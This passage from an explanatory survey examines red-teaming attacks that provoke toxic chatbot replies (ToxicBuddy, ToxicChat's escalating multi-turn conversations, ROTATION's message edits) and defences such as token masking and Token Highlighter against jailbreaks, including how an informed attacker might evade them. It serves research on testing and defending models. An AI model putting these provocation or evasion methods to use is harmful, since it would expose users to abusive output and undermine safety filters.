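Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment using only messages that a classifier judged inoffensive. The success rate fell to 15.6%, compared with 5.4% for the fine-tuned generator. With a pool of polite conversations between crowdworkers, one of the datasets used to fine-tune BlenderBot, the rates were 21.2% and 7.8%. Random inoffensive messages from that pool had worked only 0.8% of the time, so replacing a few words in well-chosen messages greatly increased the success rate.

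These rates depend on a single classifier, which scores the query and reply together, so a suggestive query might raise the score of a harmless reply. The search also learns from these scores, so it will favor queries that produce false positives as much as those that produce toxic replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be false positives.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later experiment that used the same kind of automatic feedback to attack Llama 2, Meta's safety-trained assistant. One of the generated questions asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The assistant politely replies that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier rates this reply 99% likely to be toxic.

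## Do several turns achieve more than one?

The attacks with ToxicBuddy and with Gopher's questions send one message and score one reply. But DialoGPT and BlenderBot base each reply on the whole conversation, so earlier turns may make the next reply more likely to be toxic. An attacker who keeps talking may also simply get more tries. In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an attack that holds a five-turn conversation with the chatbot, and they credit much of its success to the earlier turns.

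Chen and colleagues call their attack ToxicChat, a name easily confused with those of two datasets. ToxiChat is the collection of annotated Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues made for their study of agreement. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) is a content moderation benchmark taken from real users' conversations with the Vicuna chatbot and the Chatbot Arena demo. The online abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper also uses the name "toxicbot", apparently an unreplaced formatting command. The paper, which carries the header of the RAID 2023 security conference, uses ToxicChat throughout.

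### Queries that had failed alone

Chen and colleagues began with a pilot of ToxicBuddy queries that had not triggered a toxic reply. They made three sets of ten queries, picked five at random for each conversation, and sent 50 of these sequences to the medium DialoGPT and the BlenderBots with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Some conversations turned toxic, though they don't report how many.

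One printed example consists of five questions to DialoGPT. When the questions were sent separately, the replies scored between 0.011 and 0.450 for toxicity on the Perspective API. When all five were asked in one conversation, the last reply scored 0.666. In that conversation, DialoGPT answers the first question as if it were about somebody in sport, stays on that subject, and by the fourth reply is calling a team a dumpster fire. The fifth question is what to do for the good members of a religious minority, and DialoGPT replies that nobody can be a good member of it if they're "a dump". The conversation history seems to have supplied this insult, which probably comes from "dumpster fire" in the previous reply.

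It is less certain that the questions are harmless alone. Si and colleagues report that two of the five, the one about the minority and the one asking why Americans are so blind, drew toxic replies from the medium DialoGPT as single queries. They used beam search, while Chen and colleagues sampled DialoGPT's replies. The same question can evidently draw a toxic reply in one test but not in another, even when the conversation history is unchanged.

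The BlenderBot conversations are potentially better evidence, because Chen and colleagues used beam search with those models, so the replies don't vary by chance. If a query fails alone and then works in a conversation with the same model, the history must have changed the reply. But the pilot tested only queries that had failed alone, so it can't show that histories make toxic replies more common. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 queries work alone, and that putting a random conversation before each query only changes which 50 work. Testing the 950 that failed alone would still produce about 48 new successes, and would miss all the queries that the history made harmless.

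Chen and colleagues also concluded from the pilot that queries in rising order of toxicity work better than queries in random order, but they drew all the sequences at random and did not compare the two orders. Their evidence is that the gap between the query's score and the reply's score was larger in the conversations that turned toxic, averaging 0.5 for BlenderBot. The change from one turn to the next and the average toxicity of the queries differed little. Non-toxic queries and replies score at most 0.5, so they could hardly be 0.5 apart on average. The average must include the toxic replies, in which case the larger gap follows from how the researchers sorted the conversations.

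### Training a chatbot to escalate

The pilot gave Chen and colleagues the idea for the attack. They fine-tuned the medium-sized DialoGPT on 1,000 artificial dialogues whose toxicity rises from start to finish. Each dialogue has ten sentences, drawn from a pool of about 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Because the comments within a dialogue are unrelated, the model can learn how hostile the next message should be, but not how to build up an argument.

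The sentences are ordered in one of two ways. In "sorted ascending" (SA), a dialogue takes one comment from each tenth of the toxicity scale, from the least toxic to the most. In "split sorted ascending" (SSA), the queries come from the five least toxic tenths and the replies from the five most toxic, each in rising order. The table shows the pattern, using the midpoint of each tenth as the score.

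| Turn | SA query | SA reply | SSA query | SSA reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

ToxicChat writes the queries. SA trains it to become toxic from about the fourth turn, while SSA trains it to keep its queries below the usual toxicity cutoff of 0.5, however toxic the replies get. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one version on comments in random order and another on only non-toxic comments.

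The attacker supplies the first message, and ToxicChat writes the other four from the conversation so far, including the victim's replies. This requires only black-box access. ToxicChat receives no feedback on whether a reply was toxic, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

They expected the first message to matter a great deal. To find good ones, they used random Reddit comments to start 500 conversations between ToxicChat and the medium-sized DialoGPT, then kept the 205 different comments whose conversations had produced a toxic reply.

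### Results on DialoGPT

Chen and colleagues ran 100 five-turn conversations for each version of the attack and scored them with the Perspective API. They calculated the non-toxic-to-toxic rate per conversation instead of per exchange, and also reported the toxic sentence generation rate, the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply. The closed-world results below are for attacks on the medium DialoGPT.

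| Source of queries | Toxic sentence generation rate | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate | Average toxicity of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts | 4% | 4% | 0.049 |
| ToxicChat, random order | 10% | 7% | 0.087 |
| ToxicChat, non-toxic comments only | 12% | 8% | 0.356 |
| ToxicChat, SA | 42% | 13% | 0.355 |
| ToxicChat, SSA | 37% | 13% | 0.186 |

The 0.356 in the third row is probably a misprint, since the same version's queries average about 0.07 against other chatbots.

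Most of the 42% comes from ToxicChat being abusive, since in 29 of the 42 conversations the toxic replies came only after toxic queries. In the other 13, at least one non-toxic query got a toxic reply. SSA reached the same non-toxic-to-toxic rate with much milder queries, as its design would suggest, so an attacker doesn't need open abuse to get that rate. The 13 conversations may still have included abuse, because a conversation counts even if ToxicChat had insulted the victim a turn before the non-toxic query.

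With 100 conversations, an observed rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 21%, and the 4% for the comparison sentences is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%. ToxicChat is probably better than random sentences, but these figures are too imprecise to tell whether it is four times as good or only slightly better. However, Chen and colleagues got similar rates when they repeated some of the tests with 500 conversations and other opening sentences.

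### Results on other chatbots

The open-world test used ToxicChat against two BlenderBot models and the large DialoGPT. It also used messages that crowdworkers had written for earlier studies. Each cell gives the toxic sentence generation rate, then the non-toxic-to-toxic rate.

| Queries | BlenderBot, 90 million | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | DialoGPT, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, SA | 60% / 9% | 33% / 8% | 41% / 12% |
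| ToxicChat, SA, with the selected opening sentences | 67% / 11% | 34% / 10% | 65% / 12% |
| Openly offensive messages by crowdworkers | 76% / 10% | 24% / 4% | 3% / 6% |
| Adversarial messages by crowdworkers | 15% / 4% | 10% / 7% | 17% / 12% |
| Polite multi-turn chat by crowdworkers | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% | 0% / 0% |

One of the table's figures for openly offensive messages sent to the large DialoGPT must be wrong. These messages reportedly drew a toxic reply in 3% of conversations and a toxic reply to a non-toxic query in 6%, but the second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger.

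Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that ToxicChat outperforms all the other sources of queries. On the small BlenderBot, the openly offensive messages had a higher toxic sentence generation rate than ToxicChat (76% against 67%). On the large DialoGPT, the crowdworkers' adversarial messages matched ToxicChat's non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 12%, even though they were less than half as toxic on average (0.217 against 0.459). On the two BlenderBots, ToxicChat's lead over the adversarial messages is too small to be sure of with 100 conversations. But ToxicChat can produce such messages without paid workers, and it drew far more toxic replies overall than the adversarial messages did. When Chen and colleagues removed the replies that ParlAI's safety classifier flagged, ToxicChat's rates fell sharply but not to zero.

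The selected opening sentences raised the toxic sentence generation rate on the large DialoGPT from 41% to 65%, but hardly changed it on the large BlenderBot. This difference is not surprising, since the sentences were selected using conversations with another DialoGPT. They changed the non-toxic-to-toxic rates by at most two percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the selection itself achieved anything. In a separate closed-world test with a ToxicChat trained on comments in random order, conversations turned toxic 36% of the time with the selected sentences, 10% with openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 2% with comments from the Jigsaw collection. The paper doesn't include a comparison with unselected Reddit comments, but the 500 conversations used for the selection give a rough idea. At least 205 of them (41%) turned toxic, which is no lower than the 36% for the selected sentences.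 The paper doesn't specify which version of ToxicChat was used in those conversations, so the two figures may not be comparable. Still, the higher rate could well come from using Reddit comments in general, the kind of text DialoGPT was trained on.

### More turns are also more tries

A five-turn conversation gives the victim five chances to say something toxic. If each reply had the same probability $q$ of being a success for the attacker, whatever came before it, the share of conversations with at least one success would be

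$$1-(1-q)^5.$$

Five unrelated queries would match the closed-world result, a 13% chance that at least one works, if each had a chance $q$ of about 2.75%.

Single queries from ToxicBuddy did at least that well. The third column below applies the formula to the rates Si and colleagues measured, assuming an attacker sends five ToxicBuddy queries, each in a new conversation.

| Victim chatbot | ToxicBuddy, one query | ToxicBuddy, five queries (calculated) | ToxicChat, five turns |
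|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 2.70% | 13% | 11% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 6.67% | 29% | 10% |
| DialoGPT, medium | 8.27% | 35% | 13% |

By this count, one five-turn conversation achieves less than five one-turn conversations on two of the three chatbots, and about the same on the third. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different decoding settings and much of ToxicChat's success comes from toxic queries, which this measure ignores. Chen and colleagues describe ToxicBuddy's queries as less effective in conversation, but they never ran its full set against ToxicChat. The only ToxicBuddy queries they used were the failures in the pilot.

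Chen and colleagues' most quoted finding has a similar problem. Only 37 of the 205 opening sentences drew a toxic reply when sent alone, so the researchers conclude that single-turn tests overlook the other 82%. But an opening sentence sent alone gives the chatbot only one chance to reply toxically, while in the conversation ToxicChat followed it with four more messages, any of which may have provoked the toxic reply. Many of the other 168 sentences may have contributed nothing to that reply.

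DialoGPT's replies also vary from one attempt to the next. If each of the 205 sentences had an 18% chance of drawing a toxic reply when sent alone, testing each one once would produce about 37 successes and 168 failures, matching the reported result, even though no sentence was safer than another. Testing each one five times would find a toxic reply for about 63% of them. The paper doesn't mention repeated tests, so the 82% that failed may have done so largely by chance.

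The number of tries can't fully explain ToxicChat's higher success rate. In the closed-world test, DialoGPT also received sentences from RealToxicityPrompts in five-turn conversations, and they succeeded in only 4%. ToxicChat must therefore have had either better queries or a more useful conversation history. Better queries alone could account for the gap, because a model trained on hostile comments will write messages that are more provocative than random unfinished sentences.

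Other studies suggest that conversation history has an effect, but they don't isolate it. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an offensive reply rose with every message, but their crowdworkers were also learning how to provoke one. Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies early in a dialogue tend to be followed by more. A dialogue that starts on a hateful subject and stays on it would show the same pattern even if the chatbot responded only to the latest message.

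### A test that would settle it

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the query fixed and change only what comes before it. For a query $x$ and a history $h$, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(\text{toxic} \mid h, x) - P(\text{toxic} \mid x).$$

An experimenter could take the message just before each toxic reply in ToxicChat's conversations, send it many times with its real history and many times with none, and compare how often the replies are toxic. The comparison must use only new replies, because the original ones were selected for being toxic and would make the history appear to increase toxicity even if it had no effect.

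Adding a condition with a harmless history of the same length would show whether a hostile history matters or whether any long conversation makes toxic replies more likely. Reordering the same earlier turns would test SA's premise that toxicity has to rise step by step. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% with reasonable confidence would require about 750 sampled replies in each condition. BlenderBot with beam search gives only one reply per input, so its 750 replies would have to come from different conversations. The queries would need to include some that work alone and some that don't.

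Even a clear result would not settle whether an attacker with a limited number of messages should send them in one conversation or split them across several. Answering that requires sending the same messages once as a conversation and once separately, with the same decoding method.

### Rewriting one message in an existing conversation

Ren and colleagues' message-editing attack, ROTATION, uses the dialogue history without adding turns, since it changes only the latest message of an existing dialogue. The two test collections, one labelled for malevolence and one from Twitter, each have 6,000 dialogues averaging between four and five messages.

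In training, the reward and the penalties for the three requirements combine into a single objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\theta}\; J_r - \lambda_1(\alpha_1 - J_1) - \lambda_2(J_2 - \alpha_2) - \lambda_3(J_3 - \alpha_3).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the editing network and $J_r$ for the expected reward. $J_1$ measures how close the edited message stays to the original in meaning, $J_2$ is the logarithm of the edited message's perplexity, and $J_3$ is the malevolence that the edits add. Each $\alpha$ is a target, and the matching penalty weight $\lambda$ grows when the network misses it.

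Ren and colleagues set the target for similarity to 1.0, the score of a message compared with itself. If the target is taken literally, only an unchanged message, or one that their measure scores as identical to it, meets it. Any other edit gives up some similarity, which helps explain why the finished attack adds as much malevolence as it does.

The network needs pretraining before it can learn from DialoGPT's replies. Ren and colleagues make random edits to messages from the labelled collection and train the network to undo them. In the standard version of the attack, these messages are all malevolent, so the network is trained to restore hostile text. Without this stage, the attack drew malevolent replies only 5.6% of the time, less often than unedited messages did (9.2%).

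The evidence that the edited messages fit the conversation is thin. They scored 0.65 on an automatic measure of coherence, compared with 0.71 for the original messages. But messages with hateful words inserted at random also scored 0.71, so the measure can't be very sensitive to whether a message makes sense. Ren and colleagues say it relies on keywords. They also had crowdworkers judge 500 messages. The workers found 62% fluent and 63% consistent with the original message, but they weren't asked whether the edited message followed from the earlier turns.

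ROTATION's main competitor in these tests was a version of ToxicBuddy retrained on the same labelled collection. Unlike ROTATION, ToxicBuddy writes its queries without looking at the dialogue. For an attacker who doesn't mind repeating queries, ToxicBuddy did better, drawing malevolent replies 42.5% of the time against ROTATION's 29.4%. But it kept producing the same few lines, and after a correction for duplicates its rate fell to 12.5%, while ROTATION's was 28.4%. Human judges found the same pattern, with 46% for ToxicBuddy and 36% for ROTATION before the correction, and 23% and 36% after it.

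The edits that ROTATION learned on DialoGPT had little effect on Alpaca and Vicuna, two larger chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters each. The share of malevolent replies rose from 10.4% to 14.6% on Alpaca and from 13.0% to 14.4% on Vicuna. Ren and colleagues attribute the small effect to the difference in size and to the fact that ROTATION had not been trained against these models. Vicuna gave malevolent replies to the unedited messages more often than DialoGPT did.

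Repeated attempts made a much bigger difference than any of this. In the version with up to 18 attempts, the attacker edits a failed message and resends it at the same point in the dialogue, so the history never grows. Even the crude method of inserting hateful words at random succeeded 48.8% of the time, up from 10.4% with one attempt. If the attempts had been independent, 18 of them would have raised the rate to 86%. Some dialogues must therefore resist the attack far more than others, and retrying on a resistant one gains little. The same may be true of ToxicChat's conversations, in which case the average chance per reply that would produce its 13% is somewhat higher than 2.75%.

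## Can the words that set off a toxic reply be found and masked?

A chatbot's operator can check a draft reply before sending it and generate another if the first is toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues built a defence that looks for the word in the user's message that led to the toxic draft, hides that word from the chatbot and has the chatbot answer again. They wanted to keep the conversation on its subject, which isn't possible if the chatbot replaces every toxic draft with a canned change of topic.

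### The masking loop

The defence combines the chatbot with Toxic-bert and two attribution methods, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output.

1. The chatbot drafts a reply.
2. Toxic-bert scores the draft. If the draft passes, the chatbot sends it and the loop ends.
3. If the draft fails, one attribution method finds the token in it that contributed most to Toxic-bert's verdict (the "L1 token").
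4. The other attribution method finds the token in the query that did most to make the chatbot write the L1 token (the "L2 token").
5. The defence masks the L2 token, the chatbot drafts a new reply to what remains, and the loop returns to step 2. Each further pass masks more of the query.

A query that draws a harmless reply goes through unchanged, no matter how hostile the query is, whereas an input filter would block many hostile messages that the chatbot would have answered politely.

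### From the verdict to a word in the reply

For step 3, Mehrabi and colleagues used *Transformers Interpret*, an open-source tool whose core method is integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed this method because an ordinary gradient can overlook the very feature that produced an output. Their example is a tiny network with one input,

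$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient-based attribution attributes none of the output to the input, even though the output depends only on that input. A toxicity classifier can flatten out in the same way. Once a reply scores 0.99, a small change to its most toxic word may hardly change the score.

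Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a neutral baseline input $x'$ and following a straight line to the real input $x$. The attribution of the $i$-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the classifier's score. This is the change in that number multiplied by the average gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is one half, and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the full change in the output.

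For text, the input numbers are the token embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. The baseline can be a set of zero embeddings or a row of padding tokens, as in *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for Captum, the library behind the tool. The attributions of all the tokens add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in score between the input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

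The method doesn't always pick out the words a reader would choose. In an example from *Transformers Interpret*, a classifier labels "I love you, I like you" as positive. The word "love" gets the highest attribution, 0.78, but each "you" gets more than 0.33 and "like" only 0.19. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an odd attribution comes from the model or from the attribution method.

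### From the reply to a word in the query

Step 4 uses LERG (local explanation of response generation), which Tuan, Pryor and colleagues designed to measure how much each token of a message contributes to each token of the reply (*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, 2021). LERG deletes parts of the message at random and records how the probability of the reply changes.

There are two versions. In LERG_S, the importance of query token $x_i$ for reply token $y_j$ is

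$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x}\cup\{x_i\},\, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})\Big].$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a random selection of the other query tokens, and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the reply before $y_j$. The formula averages the effect of adding $x_i$ over many such selections, because a word may matter only in combination with others. The other version, LERG_L, fits a linear model by choosing the importances that minimise

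$$\sum_{\tilde{x}}\left(\frac{P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})}{P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})} - \sum_i \Phi_{ij}z_i\right)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the selection includes token $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Both versions measure relative changes in probability. With absolute changes, a reply token that the chatbot was almost certain to produce could appear more dependent on the query than an unlikely token, just because its probability had further to fall.

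Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on everyday conversations with two chatbots, one of them a fine-tuned DialoGPT. They removed the tokens that each attribution method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the human reply became. On this test, LERG_S beat the closest existing method by 12.8%. They also showed crowdworkers only the top 20% of a message's tokens and asked them to pick the real reply from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Workers chose correctly 56% of the time with LERG_S, 48% with LERG_L, 43% with plain gradients and 36% with randomly chosen tokens.

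LERG finds informative words but often misses some. Tuan and colleagues advise using its explanations as a reference and not relying on them fully. They tested it on replies written by people, while the defence applies it to a toxic word that the chatbot wrote. The formula can be applied to any reply, but their tests don't show how accurate it is for toxic ones.

### One exchange through the loop

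Suppose a user writes "cats seem filthy" and the chatbot drafts "they are stupid". In this example, which uses invented numbers, Toxic-bert scores the draft at 0.93 and an empty baseline at 0.01. Integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.92 among the draft's words, assigning 0.05 to "they", 0.02 to "are" and 0.85 to "stupid", which becomes the L1 token.

LERG_S then measures what each word of the query did for "stupid". The table shows the calculation for "filthy".

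| Other query words present | Probability of "stupid" without "filthy" | Probability of "stupid" with "filthy" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| cats | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16 |
| seem | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| cats, seem | 0.02 | 0.32 | 16 |

The average of the natural logarithms of the four ratios is 2.08 for "filthy". The same calculation gives 1.04 for "cats" and 0.35 for "seem", so "filthy" is the L2 token. Longer messages have too many combinations to try them all. A 12-token query has 2,048 for each token, so LERG uses a random sample.

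The defence masks "filthy", so the chatbot receives only "cats seem" followed by a gap. Its new reply, "they seem fine to me", scores 0.02 and goes to the user.

Masking reduced the probability of "stupid" after "they are" from 0.32 to 0.02, but that is only one toxic word in one reply. The chatbot could still have written a different insult, so the loop has to check each new draft.

### Results against the automatic attacks

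Mehrabi and colleagues tested the defence against their own attacks (UTSC and UAT-LM) and the original UAT trigger search, using the same 100 conversations as before. It prevented all the toxic replies to each attack, as measured by Toxic-bert. Masking one token was enough except in about a tenth of the UAT-LM cases, which needed up to three.

These percentages are probably based on few replies. Human raters had found only about 20 toxic replies per attack, and Toxic-bert is the least sensitive classifier, so for most attacks 100% may mean 20 replies or fewer.

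For comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues masked the trigger the attacker had used. An operator couldn't normally do this, because they wouldn't know which tokens are the trigger. Even with the trigger known, this simpler method prevented fewer toxic replies.

| Attack | Tokens masked | Toxic replies prevented |
|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 (most toxic candidate) | One-word trigger | 75% |
| UTSC-2 (mildest candidate that counts as toxic) | One-word trigger | 50% |
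| UTSC-3 (mildest candidate) | One-word trigger | 0% |
| UAT | One token of the trigger | 71% |
| UAT | All six tokens of the trigger | 71% |
| UAT-LM | One token of the trigger | 55% |
| UAT-LM | All six tokens of the trigger | 77% |

In the UTSC attacks, DialoGPT writes a whole message starting from the trigger. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that the words DialoGPT adds can be more toxic than the trigger and do more to provoke the toxic reply. Masking the trigger leaves those words in place. The 0% for UTSC-3 may rest on only one or two replies, since that attack drew the fewest toxic replies.

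The UAT results are harder to explain. Masking all six tokens prevented no more toxic replies than masking one, and 29% remained. Something else in the conversation must have provoked those.

Most of DialoGPT's replies are harmless, so masking almost any word in a query might replace a toxic reply with a harmless one. Masking one trigger token, chosen without looking at the reply, prevented more than half of the toxic replies to UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Masking the one token that LERG chose prevented about 90% to 100%, which suggests that attribution contributes something. Because a trigger token is hardly an arbitrary choice, masking a random token would have shown more clearly how much attribution adds, but the only other baseline was changing the topic.

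### What 100% means

The loop keeps masking tokens until Toxic-bert passes the reply. The defence can therefore score below 100% by Toxic-bert only if the loop runs out of tokens to mask or stops early, so the score is weak evidence that the final replies are acceptable. The canned change of topic also scored 100%. A single mask was usually enough, which is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it.

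Mehrabi and colleagues also scored the final replies with the Perspective API and ParlAI's safety classifier. Both showed fewer toxic replies for every attack, though the reduction was smaller than the one measured with Toxic-bert.

The test on human attacks was more demanding because it allowed only one pass. It removed 70% of the toxic replies that Mehrabi and colleagues had provoked by hand. The rate was lower than for the automatic attacks, perhaps because people spread their hostility over more words. But the 70% could mean as few as seven replies out of ten, because the sample may have been very small.

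Crowdworkers rated 27 conversations for each of the three defences, with three workers per conversation. They gave masking the highest scores for fluency and relevance. Most of its relevance ratings were moderate to good, while changing the topic rated poorly. Twenty-seven conversations are enough to show a difference this large, but too few to distinguish reliably between LERG's masks and trigger masking. Agreement between workers was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 to 0.56).

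### A hundred thousand prompts for GPT-2

Changing the topic only makes sense in conversation, but masking can be used with any model that continues a text. Mehrabi and colleagues ran one pass of the defence on GPT-2 with 100,000 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. These prompts were not designed to attack GPT-2, although some lead to toxic continuations.

One pass of the defence reduced the number of toxic continuations by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, 31% by the Perspective API and 23% by the safety classifier. This is by far the largest test of the defence, and its results are much weaker than those from the conversations.

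The other two classifiers could show low figures even if they rated every new text as non-toxic, because the defence starts only when Toxic-bert flags a draft, and Toxic-bert flags the fewest. Suppose the Perspective API flags 100 continuations and Toxic-bert flags only 40 of them. If one pass repairs 81% of the 40, it repairs about 32. Even if the Perspective API rates all the repaired texts as non-toxic, its count falls by only 32%, because the defence never processed the other 60. A more sensitive classifier in step 2 might therefore help more than better attribution, but the defence would then also mask words in more harmless exchanges.

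### Hostility without a hostile word

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail when no particular token makes a sentence toxic. Neither ToxicBuddy's question about the good members of a religious minority nor DialoGPT's reply to it contains an insult. Toxic-bert might not flag the reply, and then the defence would do nothing. If it did flag the reply, LERG would probably trace the reply to the name of the minority, the only distinctive word in the question.

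Masking that name would leave a question about nobody in particular. Masking could also harm the people the defence is meant to protect. If a chatbot tends to abuse a group when someone mentions it, masking the group's name would give members who talk about themselves answers that ignore who they are.

Replies that agree with a harmful message pose a similar problem. Toxic-bert scores only the reply, so an "I know, right?" after an insult doesn't start the loop. The replies that agreed with the user who steals from people in the park probably wouldn't start it either.

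Even a successful mask changes what the user said. In the toy exchange, the user complains that cats are filthy and the chatbot answers that they seem fine. The reply fits only by luck, because the chatbot never saw the complaint and could just as easily have said something irrelevant. It also can't object to an insult that the mask has hidden. A bland answer may be good enough for a user who was hostile on purpose, but a user who quoted someone else's insult to ask for advice would lose the point of the message.

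None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Mehrabi and colleagues varied the classifiers that the attacker used to choose a query, and the defended replies still passed Toxic-bert every time. But those attackers chose queries by how toxic the query was, without considering what would happen after masking. An attacker who knew about the loop could use a private copy of Toxic-bert, which is an open model, to look for queries that lead to toxic replies it misses. The attacker could also repeat the hostility in many different words, so that the loop has to mask most of the message before the reply passes.

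The defence doesn't need full access to the chatbot. Integrated gradients runs on the classifier, and LERG needs only the probabilities the chatbot assigns to the tokens of its reply. If these are unavailable, Mehrabi and colleagues suggest explaining the reply with a substitute model, but they expect this to make the defence less effective.

### Shrinking words instead of masking them

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, used attribution against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained assistant to answer a request it would normally refuse. Successful jailbreaks often make the assistant begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". The defence therefore measures how strongly each prompt token influences the probability of the sentence $y$ = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this":

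$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y \mid x_{1:n})\big\|_2.$$

Hu and colleagues' method selects the 25% of tokens with the most influence and multiplies their embeddings by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which weakens the tokens without removing them. They chose this "soft removal" because earlier work had found that deleting tokens made answers to harmless requests considerably worse.

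The longer version of the paper, *Token Highlighter* (2024), reports tests of the defence against six kinds of jailbreak. On the assistant Vicuna, it cut their average success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best competing defence that kept answers useful. LLaMA-Guard-2 judged the replies but played no part in the defence, so the test wasn't biased towards a good result as it was with Toxic-bert. In a control that Mehrabi and colleagues lacked, weakening randomly chosen tokens protected the assistant less well than weakening the selected ones.

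Hu and colleagues also tested their defence against two existing attacks they had adapted to get around it. One, an automatic search for garbled suffixes, raised the success rate on Vicuna by only about 10 percentage points, and the other, which rewrote prompts in plain language, raised it by about 4. An outside attacker with more time might do better.

This defence still has a downside for ordinary users. It has no equivalent of step 2, so it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, including harmless ones. In harmless prompts, it tends to select words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. The table shows the results on Vicuna when Hu and colleagues combined the defence with an instruction reminding the assistant to behave responsibly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the assistant's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older model.

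| Setting | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With $\beta = 0.5$ | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| With $\beta = 0.4$ | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| With $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| With $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.5% | 32.8% |

This method would be hard to use on DialoGPT. A jailbroken assistant often starts by agreeing to help, so the defence can check for a fixed sentence. Toxic replies have no standard opening, so Mehrabi and colleagues have to wait for a toxic draft and trace it back to the words that set it off.

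A fixed opening can also mislead. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) studies attacks hidden in images, where defences trace the first word of the reply back to parts of the image. If the attacker's chosen reply begins with the same word as a normal one, tracing that word gives little information about the attack. The study instead traces changes in the model's internal state, which worked better than first-word attribution against two recent attacks. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the influence score outside jailbreaks, to find false answers that an attacker has planted in documents a model retrieves.

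### Looking inside the model

Some recent methods look for harm in a model's internal activity, which could help when no single word causes the toxic reply. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this activity to detect harmful prompts. In one example, a user wraps a request for a copyrighted film script in a story about a magical realm. Attribution showed that the words tied to the request pushed the detector towards "harmful" in all three models examined, while the words that set up the story had no consistent effect. The detector could thus detect the request despite the story, but the prompt still contained words that named the request. ToxicBuddy's mildest questions, such as whether somebody really did anything wrong, contain no such words.

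Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, look for the cause of toxic text in attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how tokens draw on earlier ones. They select a small set of heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, then adjust the activity of those heads or retrain the model, leaving the user's message unchanged. Their tests include two collections of implicit hate, which often has no obvious keyword, so the method addresses the weakness that Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledged. It reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods, a modest gain.

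*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) also leaves the user's words unchanged. It identifies internal features associated with toxicity and steers the model away from them either constantly, whenever a feature is active anywhere in the input, or only at the tokens where it is active. Constant steering can change answers to harmless messages, much as Token Highlighter does. Steering only at the affected tokens interferes least, although, according to the study, steering with several features at once may make the text worse.

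## What did filters and safer training achieve, and at what cost?

Xu and colleagues had already tested several defences on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, including the change of topic that Mehrabi and colleagues compared with masking. Some of these defences put a classifier around the finished chatbot, while others change the training so that the chatbot is less likely to write something offensive. Xu and colleagues measured how engaging each version was as well as how safe, because a chatbot that answers every message by saying it doesn't know how to respond is inoffensive but dull.

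### A classifier on both sides of the conversation

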